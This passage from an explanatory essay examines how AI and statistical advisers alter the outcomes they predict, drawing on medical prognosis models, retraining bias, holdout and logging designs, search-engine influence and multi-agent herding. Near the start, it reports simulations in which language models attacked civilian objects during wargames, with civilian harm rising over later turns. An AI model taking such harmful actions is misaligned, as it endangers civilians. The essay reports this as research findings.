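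Some decline is unavoidable when most of the facts are missing, and the study doesn't show how human officers would have done with the same information. Its scoring also gives points for selecting targets and allocating forces, so a model that withheld recommendations until it knew more would probably have scored badly.

Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in which the models chose actions over many turns. All three attacked civilian objects in some simulations. The average score for civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Companies have since released stronger models than those in either study.

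Neither study tests a feedback loop directly. Li and colleagues removed information at random, whereas a strike removes evidence about the people or places the adviser nominated. In Drinkall's simulations, the models' actions could affect later turns, but the study measured what the models attacked, not whether they allowed for their own effect on the evidence. The rise in harm may just reflect a worsening crisis.

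### Where errors are easier to find

An aid agency has far better opportunities to discover its mistakes than an army does.

| | Aid | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before feedback | Months to years, with regular surveys | Behaviour may change within hours, but findings about who was hit can take months or never come |
| Independent check | Household visits, sales records | Investigation on the ground, often impossible during fighting |
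| Randomisation | Often acceptable when money is short | Unacceptable for deciding whom to attack |
| Reversal | Payments can start late or stop | Deaths are permanent |

The independent check matters most. An agency can visit households it turned down and find out how poor they are, whereas a lender never sees what refused applicants would have done. But a check is only independent if people believe it is, as the Indonesian survey illustrates. Sales records met that condition more easily than the survey did.

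Aid agencies can also randomise without withholding aid. The Indonesian experiment varied only the questions, and the government didn't use answers to the new questions to decide who received aid. An army can't choose its targets by lottery, but it could choose at random which nominations get a second investigation before anyone acts on them. If investigators with separate sources examined 100 random nominations and found 15 to be wrong, the error rate would probably lie between 8% and 22%. That estimate wouldn't depend on how a strike changed the evidence.

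An aid agency that wrongly leaves out a family can partly reverse the mistake by correcting its list and paying the family the next month. The late payment can replace the lost money but not the meals the family missed while waiting. An army that discovers a mistaken strike cannot reverse it and can only try to prevent another.

### When can a human reviewer break the loop?

Israel says that a human must approve every lethal or destructive action, and there is a good case for such a rule. A reviewer who rejects a mistaken nomination prevents the strike and its effects on later evidence. Reviewers may also have knowledge that the software lacks. Wood and colleagues note that a system poorly trained in a local dialect could treat a harmless expression as suspicious. A reviewer who speaks the dialect could spot the error.

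How much a reviewer can add depends on what they can see. Let E be all the evidence in the file. If the reviewer has nothing else to go on, approval doesn't change the probability that the nomination is correct:

P(correct | E, approved) = P(correct | E).

The review may still be useful, because software can misread the evidence and a careful person may read it better. But the reviewer has no way to discover that a report in the file is false, or that a strike last week made it out of date.

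Suppose the evidence in the file gives a nomination an 80% chance of being correct. If a separate source that confirms 90% of correct nominations and 20% of wrong ones also confirms this one, the chance rises to 95%. If the second source only summarizes the evidence in the file, the chance is still 80%. A log that counted either the summary or the reviewer's approval as a separate confirmation would wrongly show 95%.

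Reviewers can fail even when they have separate evidence. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents a recommendation may lead people to accept it too readily, and a reviewer with little time may never open the other source. Reviewers may also act in their own interest. Colombia's local officials were well placed to correct the formula's mistakes about their neighbours, but some apparently changed scores for political gain.

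Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all read the same file. Reviewers need an observation from a source that played no part in the nomination and that earlier strikes haven't affected. If they can't get one, they can still refuse approval and record the nomination as unverified, so that no later model learns from it as a confirmed case.

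## Can an adviser remain accurate while its advice does harm?

A hospital usually knows which of its patients lived, whereas an army may never learn who died in a strike. The hospital can therefore compare nearly all of a model's forecasts with what happened, whether or not the patient was treated. Even so, the model's accuracy score can stay high while its advice causes deaths, and can fall because its advice saves patients.

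### Treating the wrong patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival, for whom the side effects seem easier to justify. Researchers use the hospital's records to build a model that predicts whether a patient will live another six months, based on how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they get low forecasts and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who benefited while still giving it to patients who don't.

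Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. With radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second. When a model gives only two different forecasts, its AUC is

AUC = ½(sensitivity + specificity).

*Sensitivity* here is the share of survivors who had the higher forecast, and *specificity* is the share of those who died who had the lower one. When everyone received radiotherapy, both were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, sensitivity is 60 out of 80 and specificity is 80 out of 120, so the AUC is 0.71. The model now ranks patients better, even though 20 more of them have died.

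Calibration gets worse at first, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, its forecast for these patients becomes 20%. Doctors keep withholding radiotherapy, 20% survive, and the model is perfectly calibrated. It is also stable in the formal sense, so further retraining would not reveal the mistake.

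Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention scores for small-cell lung cancer that help doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, on the assumption that more treatment would be futile. Whether the scores do harm depends on whether that assumption is right, and measuring their accuracy can't show whether it is.

### What a change in AUC means

The general result covers a simple setting in which a feature X divides patients into two groups, a treatment T is given or withheld, and an outcome Y happens (Y = 1) or doesn't. The earlier policy, π₀, treated everyone or no one. The new policy, π_f, treats a patient only if the model's forecast f(x) is above a threshold λ, so it treats one group and not the other. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

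The treatment then changes for exactly one group, and that group's chance of the outcome changes by

P_f(Y = 1 | x) − P₀(Y = 1 | x) = [π_f(x) − π₀(x)] · τ(x),

where τ(x) = P(Y = 1 | x, do(T = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | x, do(T = 0)) is the effect of treatment on the group. For patients with fast-growing tumours, π falls from 1 to 0 and τ is 0.2, so their chance of survival falls by 20 percentage points.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They proved that this happens, whatever the initial AUC, if the treatment doesn't lower the chance of Y = 1 in either group. The policy either withdraws treatment from the group with the lower forecast, which lowers that group's chance of Y = 1, or extends treatment to the group with the higher forecast, which raises that group's chance. Both changes make patients easier to rank, but if Y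 is survival, more patients die when treatment is withdrawn and fewer die when it is extended. An inspector can't tell which has happened without knowing the earlier policy and whether the outcome is desirable.

| Outcome that the model forecasts | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Desirable, such as survival | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
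| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The first row covers the radiotherapy example. The last row would apply if doctors started giving a new heart drug only to people at high risk. If the drug works, the AUC falls, as it did when the school tutored its high-risk pupils.

The table has limited practical use because few hospitals have treated everyone or no one, and most models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only when a hospital has already deployed a model without a proper evaluation and needs to work out whether the model did harm.

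Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran a numerical experiment to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models need unusual conditions. They varied the effects of the feature and the treatment, with odds ratios of up to 2.5 for each. (An odds ratio of 2.5 would raise a 40% chance to about 63%.) In the main results they kept only cases in which the treatment helped on average, since regulators seldom approve treatments that don't. Harmful self-fulfilling models still appeared, even without large differences in how the two groups responded to treatment, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The researchers chose the range of effects themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

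### A model that stays calibrated

If a model is calibrated on the old records, then f(x) = P₀(Y = 1 | x) for each group. If it is still calibrated after deployment, f(x) = P_f(Y = 1 | x) as well. The two probabilities must then be equal, so

[π_f(x) − π₀(x)] · τ(x) = 0.

If a model stays calibrated once it is in use, then for each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or the change hasn't affected the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for deciding on treatment.

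That goes slightly too far, because a hospital may care about more than the outcome in the forecast. Suppose it had instead used the model to withdraw radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

The result also depends on each forecast applying to a single group. In a larger model, a forecast of 40% might cover two equally large groups of patients. If the new policy raises survival by ten points in one group and lowers it by ten in the other, average survival is still 40%.

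In the simple setting, miscalibration is more informative than AUC. If the model forecasts 40% survival and only 20% of patients survive, the new policy did harm, whereas if 60% survive, it helped. In a real hospital, new drugs or sicker patients could produce the same gap. Developers also tend to respond by refitting the model, which removes the sign that something has changed.

### When doctors withdraw life support

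The same problem arises in practice with patients in a coma. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) describe how doctors who expect a poor outcome may withdraw life-sustaining treatment, after which the patient dies. Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) counts their cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction changed how they died. The records look the same for a patient who would have died anyway and one who would have recovered, so doctors can't tell from the records which predictions were wrong.

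Retraining can make such a forecast more pessimistic. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts the chance at 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They die without ECMO, and the retrained model puts the chance at 0%. If ECMO meanwhile improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out.

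*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would stop the forecast from falling to 0%, but it wouldn't show how well ECMO now works. To learn that, the developers would need results from patients who received ECMO despite a poor forecast, and the article suggests looking for such cases in large data sets.

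### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model flags patients with sepsis who are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When doctors give a flagged patient fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, the warning is recorded as a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate the better the treatment works.

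Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often doctors follow the model's advice, because if they follow it often, a loss of accuracy may be a sign of success. But this measurement alone isn't enough to tell whether the treatment helped. Suppose doctors treat all 100 patients who triggered a warning, and 10 develop low blood pressure. The hospital's records would be the same whether 40 would have developed it without treatment and the treatment prevented 30 cases, or only 10 would have and the treatment did nothing.

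### Retraining on patients whom the model helped

The mistake becomes more dangerous when developers use these records to train a replacement. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, showed that the new model estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)],

where ρ₀ is the old risk score and do(ρ₀) means calculating it and giving it to people who can act on it. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, this is the patient's risk when doctors can see the old score. The hospital then takes the old score away.

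One of their examples is a drug that raises the risk of an emergency admission to hospital. Suppose 100 patients take the drug, and the risk is 30% for those who stay on it and 10% for those who stop. The first risk score correctly gives them all 30%. Doctors take 80 of them off the drug, and 14 of the 100 are admitted. Developers then fit a new score to the patients' original records, which list all 100 as taking the drug, and to their outcomes. The new score gives people on the drug a risk of 14%. If doctors consider that too low to act on and leave the next 100 patients on the drug, 30 of them will be admitted, and the following update will raise the score back to 30%.

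This can happen even when doctors change their treatment gradually. Liley and colleagues assumed that doctors do more when the score is higher, and that doing more lowers the risk. The reaction function then slopes downwards, so there is exactly one self-consistent score, and each update overshoots it. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, the updates end up alternating between two values, as in the epidemic example, unless they start at the self-consistent score.

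When the updates settle, the score may still be a poor guide to treatment. Two patients might both end up with a score of 20%, one because treatment has halved a risk of 40% and the other because treatment has no effect on a risk of 20%. Doctors who go by the score will give them equal attention, although only the first benefits. Liley and colleagues proved more generally that acting on the settled score does not necessarily prevent as many bad outcomes as a limited budget allows. They also showed that a better method of fitting the score can appear less accurate once doctors act on it, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

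The figure of 14% is correct as long as doctors also keep using the old score. Liley and colleagues therefore considered keeping the earlier scores in use alongside each new one, with doctors responding to each in turn. Under simple conditions this moves all patients towards the same level of risk, but the cost has no limit, and under other conditions the scores become chaotic.

### Simulations with hospital records

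Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023) estimated the size of the problem in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. In the first of three scenarios, a model forecast deaths after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one, and simulated using it in the next. They changed some of the deaths it had correctly forecast into survivals, to represent successful warnings, and then retrained the model.

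At the lowest rate tested, warnings prevented 5% of the correctly forecast deaths. After one round of retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 for every 100 patients who would have lived. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that across the published simulations, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

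Successful warnings may not explain the whole decline in specificity. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them, and such deaths are hard for any model to forecast. Average specificity across all rounds was 0.60 when the model had no influence, 0.48 when warnings prevented 5% of the forecast deaths, and 0.41 when they prevented 50%. Most of the decline had already occurred at 5%, the lowest rate, as one would expect if neglect caused part of it.

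In the second scenario, a hospital used a model that warned of kidney injury and later built a new model to forecast deaths. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the first model's warnings succeeded half the time, they prevented 185 of those deaths, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A developer can therefore face this problem because of a different model, perhaps without knowing that anyone used it.

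In the third scenario, both models ran at once. Acting on one forecast changed the patient's condition, which made the other forecast out of date. When doctors acted on 75% of the correct warnings, the share of forecasts that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. These figures probably overstate the decline, because the researchers counted a forecast as invalid whenever doctors had already acted on the other one, even if it would still have been right.

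Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a forecast, and tried adding a feature that marked those patients. Neither repair fully restored performance. Leaving the patients out removes many of the sickest from the training data, and models given the marker relied on it too heavily. Both repairs also require a record of which forecasts doctors acted on. In a Mount Sinai press release about the study, Vaid urged health systems to start keeping one promptly.

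Avoiding retraining isn't safe either. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that forecasts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, the model's average AUC from 2018 to 2023 was 0.875, and it did worst between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893. Nobody acted on the forecasts in this simulation, so the new records reflected changes in patients and care, with no influence from the model.

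### What trials and causal models can solve

Most of these problems come from using accuracy to judge whether advice helps. A hospital can instead run a trial that gives the model to some doctors or wards at random, and compare how their patients do with the patients of those without it. Such a trial would have shown that the radiotherapy policy was harming patients, regardless of the model's AUC. It can also show that a warning system saves lives even when its warnings look wrong.

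Trials are expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that the model may be out of date by the end. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose international definition changed in 2016, after which models trained on the old definition performed erratically. It argues that a trial running through such a change would be badly confounded. But the change would reach both arms of the trial at the same time, so the comparison would still be fair. It is less clear whether the result would apply to the model the hospital uses next.

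The other solution is to forecast what would happen under each treatment. For the radiotherapy patients, such a model would give those with slow-growing tumours a 60% chance of survival with or without treatment, and those with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance with treatment and 20% without it. Doctors could see that only the patients with fast-growing tumours benefit. The forecasts would also remain correct when the hospital changed its policy, because they don't depend on who usually gets treated.

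However, the hospital couldn't have built this model from its own records. It had treated everyone, so it had no data on survival without radiotherapy, just as a lender has no repayment data for groups it always refuses. It would have needed a trial or records from a hospital with a different policy. When doctors treat only some patients, they usually choose them for medical reasons, so a causal model has to assume that the records include everything that affected both the choice and the outcome. *Precision medicine in sepsis* (2026) discusses the AI Clinician, a system that learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from past care. Patients died less often when their doctors had given doses similar to the ones it recommended, but that doesn't show that following the system would save lives. The review calls for hospitals to test any such recommendation in randomised comparisons.

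Clinical practice and guidance still rely heavily on accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the results of early warning systems as mixed. Some led to more treatment. After a hospital group introduced another early warning system, its patients' death rate fell, though other changes in care could explain the drop. Developers judge most such systems on predictive accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found the same emphasis in the monitoring plans of American and European medical regulators. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance.

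According to *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a hospital that can't run a trial would need to record whether the doctor considered the model's recommendation, what the doctor then decided, and what treatment the patient received. Most records contain only the treatment. If a model recommends a drug and the patient gets it, the doctor may have followed the advice or may have already planned to prescribe it. If the patient doesn't get it, the doctor may have disagreed, or the patient may have refused.

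## How can the influence of advice be measured?

To learn what difference its model's recommendations made, a hospital needs to compare similar patients who received different advice. Records of the recommendations, the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes may not allow this comparison, because the model normally gives similar patients the same advice.

### Why ordinary logs fall short

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, define the quantity to measure as

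M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

M is the average outcome Y for cases with features x when someone sets the forecast to ŷ, so each kind of case has its own reaction function. They proved that if the forecast has some effect and is a fixed function of the features, no log, however large, can determine M without further assumptions.

Records of forecasts and outcomes don't always show whether the forecasts had an effect. Suppose a school's adviser uses only a pupil's absence, x, measured from 0 to 1, to forecast a dropout risk of 0.5x, and pupils then drop out at a rate of 0.3x. Absence may lead to a rate of 0.3x, with no effect from the forecast. Or absence may lead to a rate of 0.5x without the forecast, while each point of forecast risk prompts enough help to lower the rate by 0.4 points, which gives 0.5x − 0.4(0.5x) = 0.3x. Both explanations fit the records equally well. But if the school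 switched the adviser off, the rate among pupils with x = 1 would stay at 30% under the first explanation and rise to 50% under the second.

Giving the forecast to a new model as an extra input doesn't solve the problem. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on American census data. When the forecasts were a fixed linear function of the features, the new model attributed the outcome entirely to the forecasts. Its predictions under a different adviser were worse than those of a model that did not use the forecasts.

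Logs from language models have a similar weakness. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) discusses routers, which send each query to one of several models. Suppose a large model correctly answers 95% of easy queries and 70% of hard ones, while a small model correctly answers 90% and 50%. If 90% of the large model's queries are hard and 90% of the small model's are easy, the large model succeeds 72.5% of the time and the small one 86%. The weaker model looks better, and a longer log would only make the wrong comparison more precise. An analyst who knows which queries were hard can compare the models on those alone, but only if the router sent some hard queries to each.

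### When a log is enough

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three conditions under which one can measure a forecast's effect from a log. The most dependable is random variation. If the adviser adds random noise to its forecasts, pupils with the same absence receive different forecasts, and any systematic difference in their outcomes comes from the forecast. In the simulation, which had 200,000 cases, a little noise was enough. But noise of a few points is little help in predicting the effect of a future model whose forecasts are 30 points higher, so the researchers recommend changing a model gradually.

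An analyst can also measure the forecast's effect without randomness if the adviser's formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose that absence itself raises the dropout rate linearly, while the forecast is proportional to the square of absence. Any curve in the dropout rate must then come from the forecast, and the size of the curve gives the strength of the effect. Modern models are often complicated enough for this to work. However, the analyst can't confirm from the log that the direct effect of absence is linear. If it is curved, the analyst will mistake that curve for the adviser's influence.

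The remaining condition is that the forecast takes only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Absence varies smoothly but the label switches at a particular level of absence, so a sudden change in outcomes at that level is probably due to the label. This gives the label's effect on pupils near the cut-off. Extending it to all pupils requires assuming that the label changes everyone's risk by the same amount.

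### Designs that create a comparison

A developer who controls how an adviser is deployed can arrange a comparison in advance. The simplest design is a *holdout*, a random group of cases for which the adviser makes its forecast but nobody sees it. Suppose an adviser handles 10,000 cases. In the 9,000 where people see its advice, the event it warns about happens 12% of the time. In the 1,000 where nobody sees it, the event happens 18% of the time. The estimated effect of the advice is 12% − 18% = −6 percentage points. Its standard error is

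√(0.12 × 0.88/9,000 + 0.18 × 0.82/1,000) = 0.0126,

or 1.26 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, either side of the estimate, so the advice probably prevents between 3.5 and 8.5 events per 100 cases.

Over 90% of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Splitting the cases evenly would narrow the interval to 1.4 points either side, but another 4,000 people would go without advice, and if the estimate is right, 240 more of them would suffer the event than if they had been advised. Comparing the adviser's forecasts for the holdout with the outcomes also shows how accurately it predicts what happens without its advice, because nobody acted on those forecasts.

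A hospital that is unwilling to withhold warnings it believes save lives could instead add a little random noise to every forecast it shows, and measure how outcomes change with the noise. Small changes have small effects, which are hard to detect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 10,000 cases with an event rate of 12% give the slope of the reaction function to within about ±0.32, which is too imprecise to distinguish a slope of 0.3 from no effect. Increasing the noise to 5 points would narrow the margin to ±0.13. Reaching the same precision with 2-point noise would take 62,500 cases.

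Many advisers issue a warning only above a cut-off, so cases just below and just above it can be compared without randomisation. Suppose the event happens in 25% of 400 cases with forecasts just below the cut-off and 18% of 400 cases just above it. The warning then appears to prevent 7 events per 100 cases, give or take 5.7. The evidence from Wisconsin's schools comes from this kind of comparison. The comparison is fair only if nobody can choose which side a case falls on, as Colombia's local officials apparently could. It also provides little information about cases far above the cut-off, where a warning might have a much larger or smaller effect.

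Staggered introduction suits an organisation that can't install an adviser everywhere at once. A hospital group could draw lots to decide which hospitals get it first, and use those still waiting as the comparison. If the event rate falls from 20% to 14% in the first hospitals and from 20% to 18% in the others over the same months, the estimated effect is −4 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the first hospitals alone would give −6. No comparison group remains once the last hospital gets the adviser, so the design can miss effects that take years to appear.

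### What to log

All these designs depend on records that many organisations don't keep.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The advice as given, with the time and the model version | Nobody can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the features |
| The probability that the case would receive that advice | Analysts can't correct for cases that were more likely to receive it |
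| Who saw the advice, and when | Advice that nobody read looks like advice that didn't work |
| What the decision-maker did | A weak effect could mean that people ignored the advice or that the action failed |
| Why they did it | A decision they had already made looks like influence |
| Outcomes, including those of the holdout | There is nothing to compare the advised cases with |

The reason for a decision is the hardest item to record accurately, since people may not know how much the advice swayed them. It is more reliable to ask for their intended decision before they see the advice, but committing to a decision may make them less willing to change it.

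### How far people follow AI advice

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, recorded people's decisions before and after they saw advice. The participants were 400 South Korean employees who invest their own workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. The aggressive portfolio put half the money into two risky products. The conservative one spread it over ten products, with 40% in the two safest.

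The researchers placed every participant's portfolio p on a line between the conservative recommendation, r_C, and the aggressive one, r_A:

a(p) = (r_A − r_C)·(p − r_C) / ‖r_A − r_C‖².

The conservative recommendation scores 0 on this scale and the aggressive one scores 1. After adjustment for first choices, final portfolios scored 0.368 higher among people who saw the aggressive recommendation than among people who saw the conservative one, with a 95% interval from 0.303 to 0.433. Seeing the aggressive recommendation instead of the conservative one therefore moved people's portfolios by about 37% of the distance between the two.

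Most people compromised between their first portfolio and the recommended one. After seeing the advice, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half of what it suggested. A short written rationale made no detectable difference. Only 3% of first portfolios had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but 27% of people believed that theirs did. People who wrongly believed this changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change was towards the advice. The researchers asked about the belief only after people had made their final choice, so the belief may not be why they followed the advice less closely.

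Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that the content of advice matters. The exact figure may not carry over to other decisions, because the pension balance was hypothetical (although participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won) and the recommendations came from models available in spring 2024. Everyone received advice, so the experiment compares two recommendations rather than advice with no advice.

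Uptake also affects how to interpret a holdout. The estimate of −6 points in the earlier example is an average over all advised cases, including those where the advice changed nothing. If the advice changed decisions in 40% of cases and had no effect in the rest, the effect in that 40% was −6/0.4 = −15 points. If people later trusted the adviser more and its advice changed 60% of decisions, the overall effect might grow to −9 points. A measurement of influence can become outdated even if the adviser stays the same.

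Comparing the people who followed the advice with those who ignored it would not give the −15 points. For example, doctors may follow a warning mainly when a patient already looks ill, and those patients would do worse than the others even if the warning helped them.

### From one user to a million

Suppose an assistant advises people with $10,000 in savings to move 10% of it into a small fund, and on average they move 37% of the recommended amount. One saver's $370 doesn't affect the fund's price, but a million savers would move $370 million, which could push the price up. The assistant's next data would then include a rise caused by its own advice. An experiment with 400 savers could measure the 37% pass-through accurately but miss the effect on the price.

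Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change the behaviour of a whole population:

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is the user's current data, such as what they click on or buy, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference between the two. Performative power is the average difference under the available action that would change behaviour most. Because it is a maximum, an experiment with any one action gives a lower limit on performative power.

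Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits how much more a firm can gain by steering than by learning, so a firm with little of it can do hardly any better than fit its model to the current data. In their simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, and being able to tailor predictions to individuals increases it. If two firms offer interchangeable services, neither has any, because users can switch instead of adapting.

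### Measuring the power of a search engine

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power in online search without help from the search companies. Its 85 recruits installed a browser extension that rearranged results on Google and Bing. For each search, the extension randomly chose to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide ads and shopping boxes. It made any changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

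Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its click rate from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced the rate by 27 percentage points. On pages that also had a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the data, the ads, the box and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%. The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not be typical users, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

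Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that used clicks to evaluate its ranking would therefore have produced evidence for any of the orders tested. Quality still mattered, since the result Google originally ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the other results did there.

The log contained the position and type of each clicked item, the arrangement shown, and some facts about the page, such as whether it had ads. It did not contain the search terms or the sites people visited. Measuring influence therefore doesn't always require detailed personal records.

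A click rate on one page is not yet a measure of power over a business. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a calculation for a shopping site that competes with Google's own service. Suppose 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google, and 70% of that arrives while the site is among the top two results. If the average loss from a demotion is 0.8 × 66%, to allow for a smaller effect in second place, Google can influence

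0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the traffic. The result would be small if either Google's share of the traffic or its effect on clicks were small.

### When one user's advice affects another

Generalizing from 85 people to all Google users requires assuming that one person's clicks don't affect another's. Statisticians call such effects *interference*. Over a few months, interference between people who search separately is probably slight. Each person's earlier searches could still affect their later ones, for example if bad results made them trust the search engine less. The European Commission's case involved an experiment on Bing that ended after one week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their own changes small for this reason.

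For many other advisers, interference makes a simple holdout misleading. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and there are 200 vacancies. An adviser helps 500 of them, chosen at random, and 120 find jobs, compared with 80 of the other 500. The advice appears to raise the chance of finding a job from 16% to 24%. But employers would have filled all 200 vacancies anyway, so the advised group took 20 jobs that the others would have got. If the adviser helped everyone, the rate would be 20%, the same as if it helped no one.

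Interference can also hide an effect. Drivers in a holdout who never see the navigation app still sit in the traffic jam it causes, so their journeys may take as long as everyone else's. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' notation from 2022, interference means that

E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))].

The left side is what happens to person i when everyone gets the new model, and the right side is what happens when only that person's forecast changes. An ordinary holdout is designed to measure something closer to the right side, but a developer about to release a model needs to know the left side.

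The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups that rarely interact, such as towns, so that either everyone in a town gets the advice or no one does. This makes the estimate much less precise, because people in the same town have similar outcomes for other reasons. Suppose the 10,000 cases from the earlier example come from 20 towns with 500 cases each, and the correlation between outcomes within a town is just 0.02. The cases then carry about as much information as 911 independent ones, and the interval becomes 3.3 times as wide. Even with ten towns in each group, the margin would be 4.6 points either side, barely small enough to detect a 6-point effect.

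Developers can learn more by also varying the share of people who get advice, with 10% in some towns and 90% in others. Comparing advised people across towns shows how the effect changes with scale, and comparing unadvised people shows how much the advice affects those who never received it.

### Why a small pilot can give the wrong sign

An adviser's influence also depends on who its users deal with. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) model a population that follows instructions from a few AI providers, each trying to do the best for its own users. They prove that, in a single round of play, sharing an adviser can create new equilibria only when a provider guides people in more than one role, such as both buyers and sellers.

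One example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two people each choose whether to cooperate. Each loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that person loses 5 and the other loses nothing. Someone acting alone does better by refusing, whatever the other person does. But a provider that guides 90% of the population usually advises both people in a pair, so it does best by telling its users to cooperate. A provider with the other 10% does best by telling its users to refuse. The large provider's users then lose 2.3 on average, while the small provider's users lose 0.4. In other games, the larger provider's users do better, or a medium-sized provider's users do best.

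The same payoffs show how a pilot can mislead. Suppose everyone else refuses, and a provider tests the advice to cooperate on 10% of the population. Those users lose 4.7 on average, compared with 4 if they had refused, so the advice appears harmful. If 90% of the population received the advice, those users would lose only 2.3 on average, a benefit that a more precise pilot at 10% would not reveal.

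Shaki and colleagues also proved that when providers meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any outcome, including lasting cooperation, that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. All these results assume that users follow their instructions exactly. If users follow them only partly, as in the pension experiment, a provider has less control over the outcome than its share of users suggests.

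### When AI advisers follow one another

AI systems increasingly use one another's output, so an adviser can influence other advisers as well as people. To measure this influence, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. The adaptation used 13 language models and 48 newly written songs. A model with an assigned personality played each simulated user, who picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

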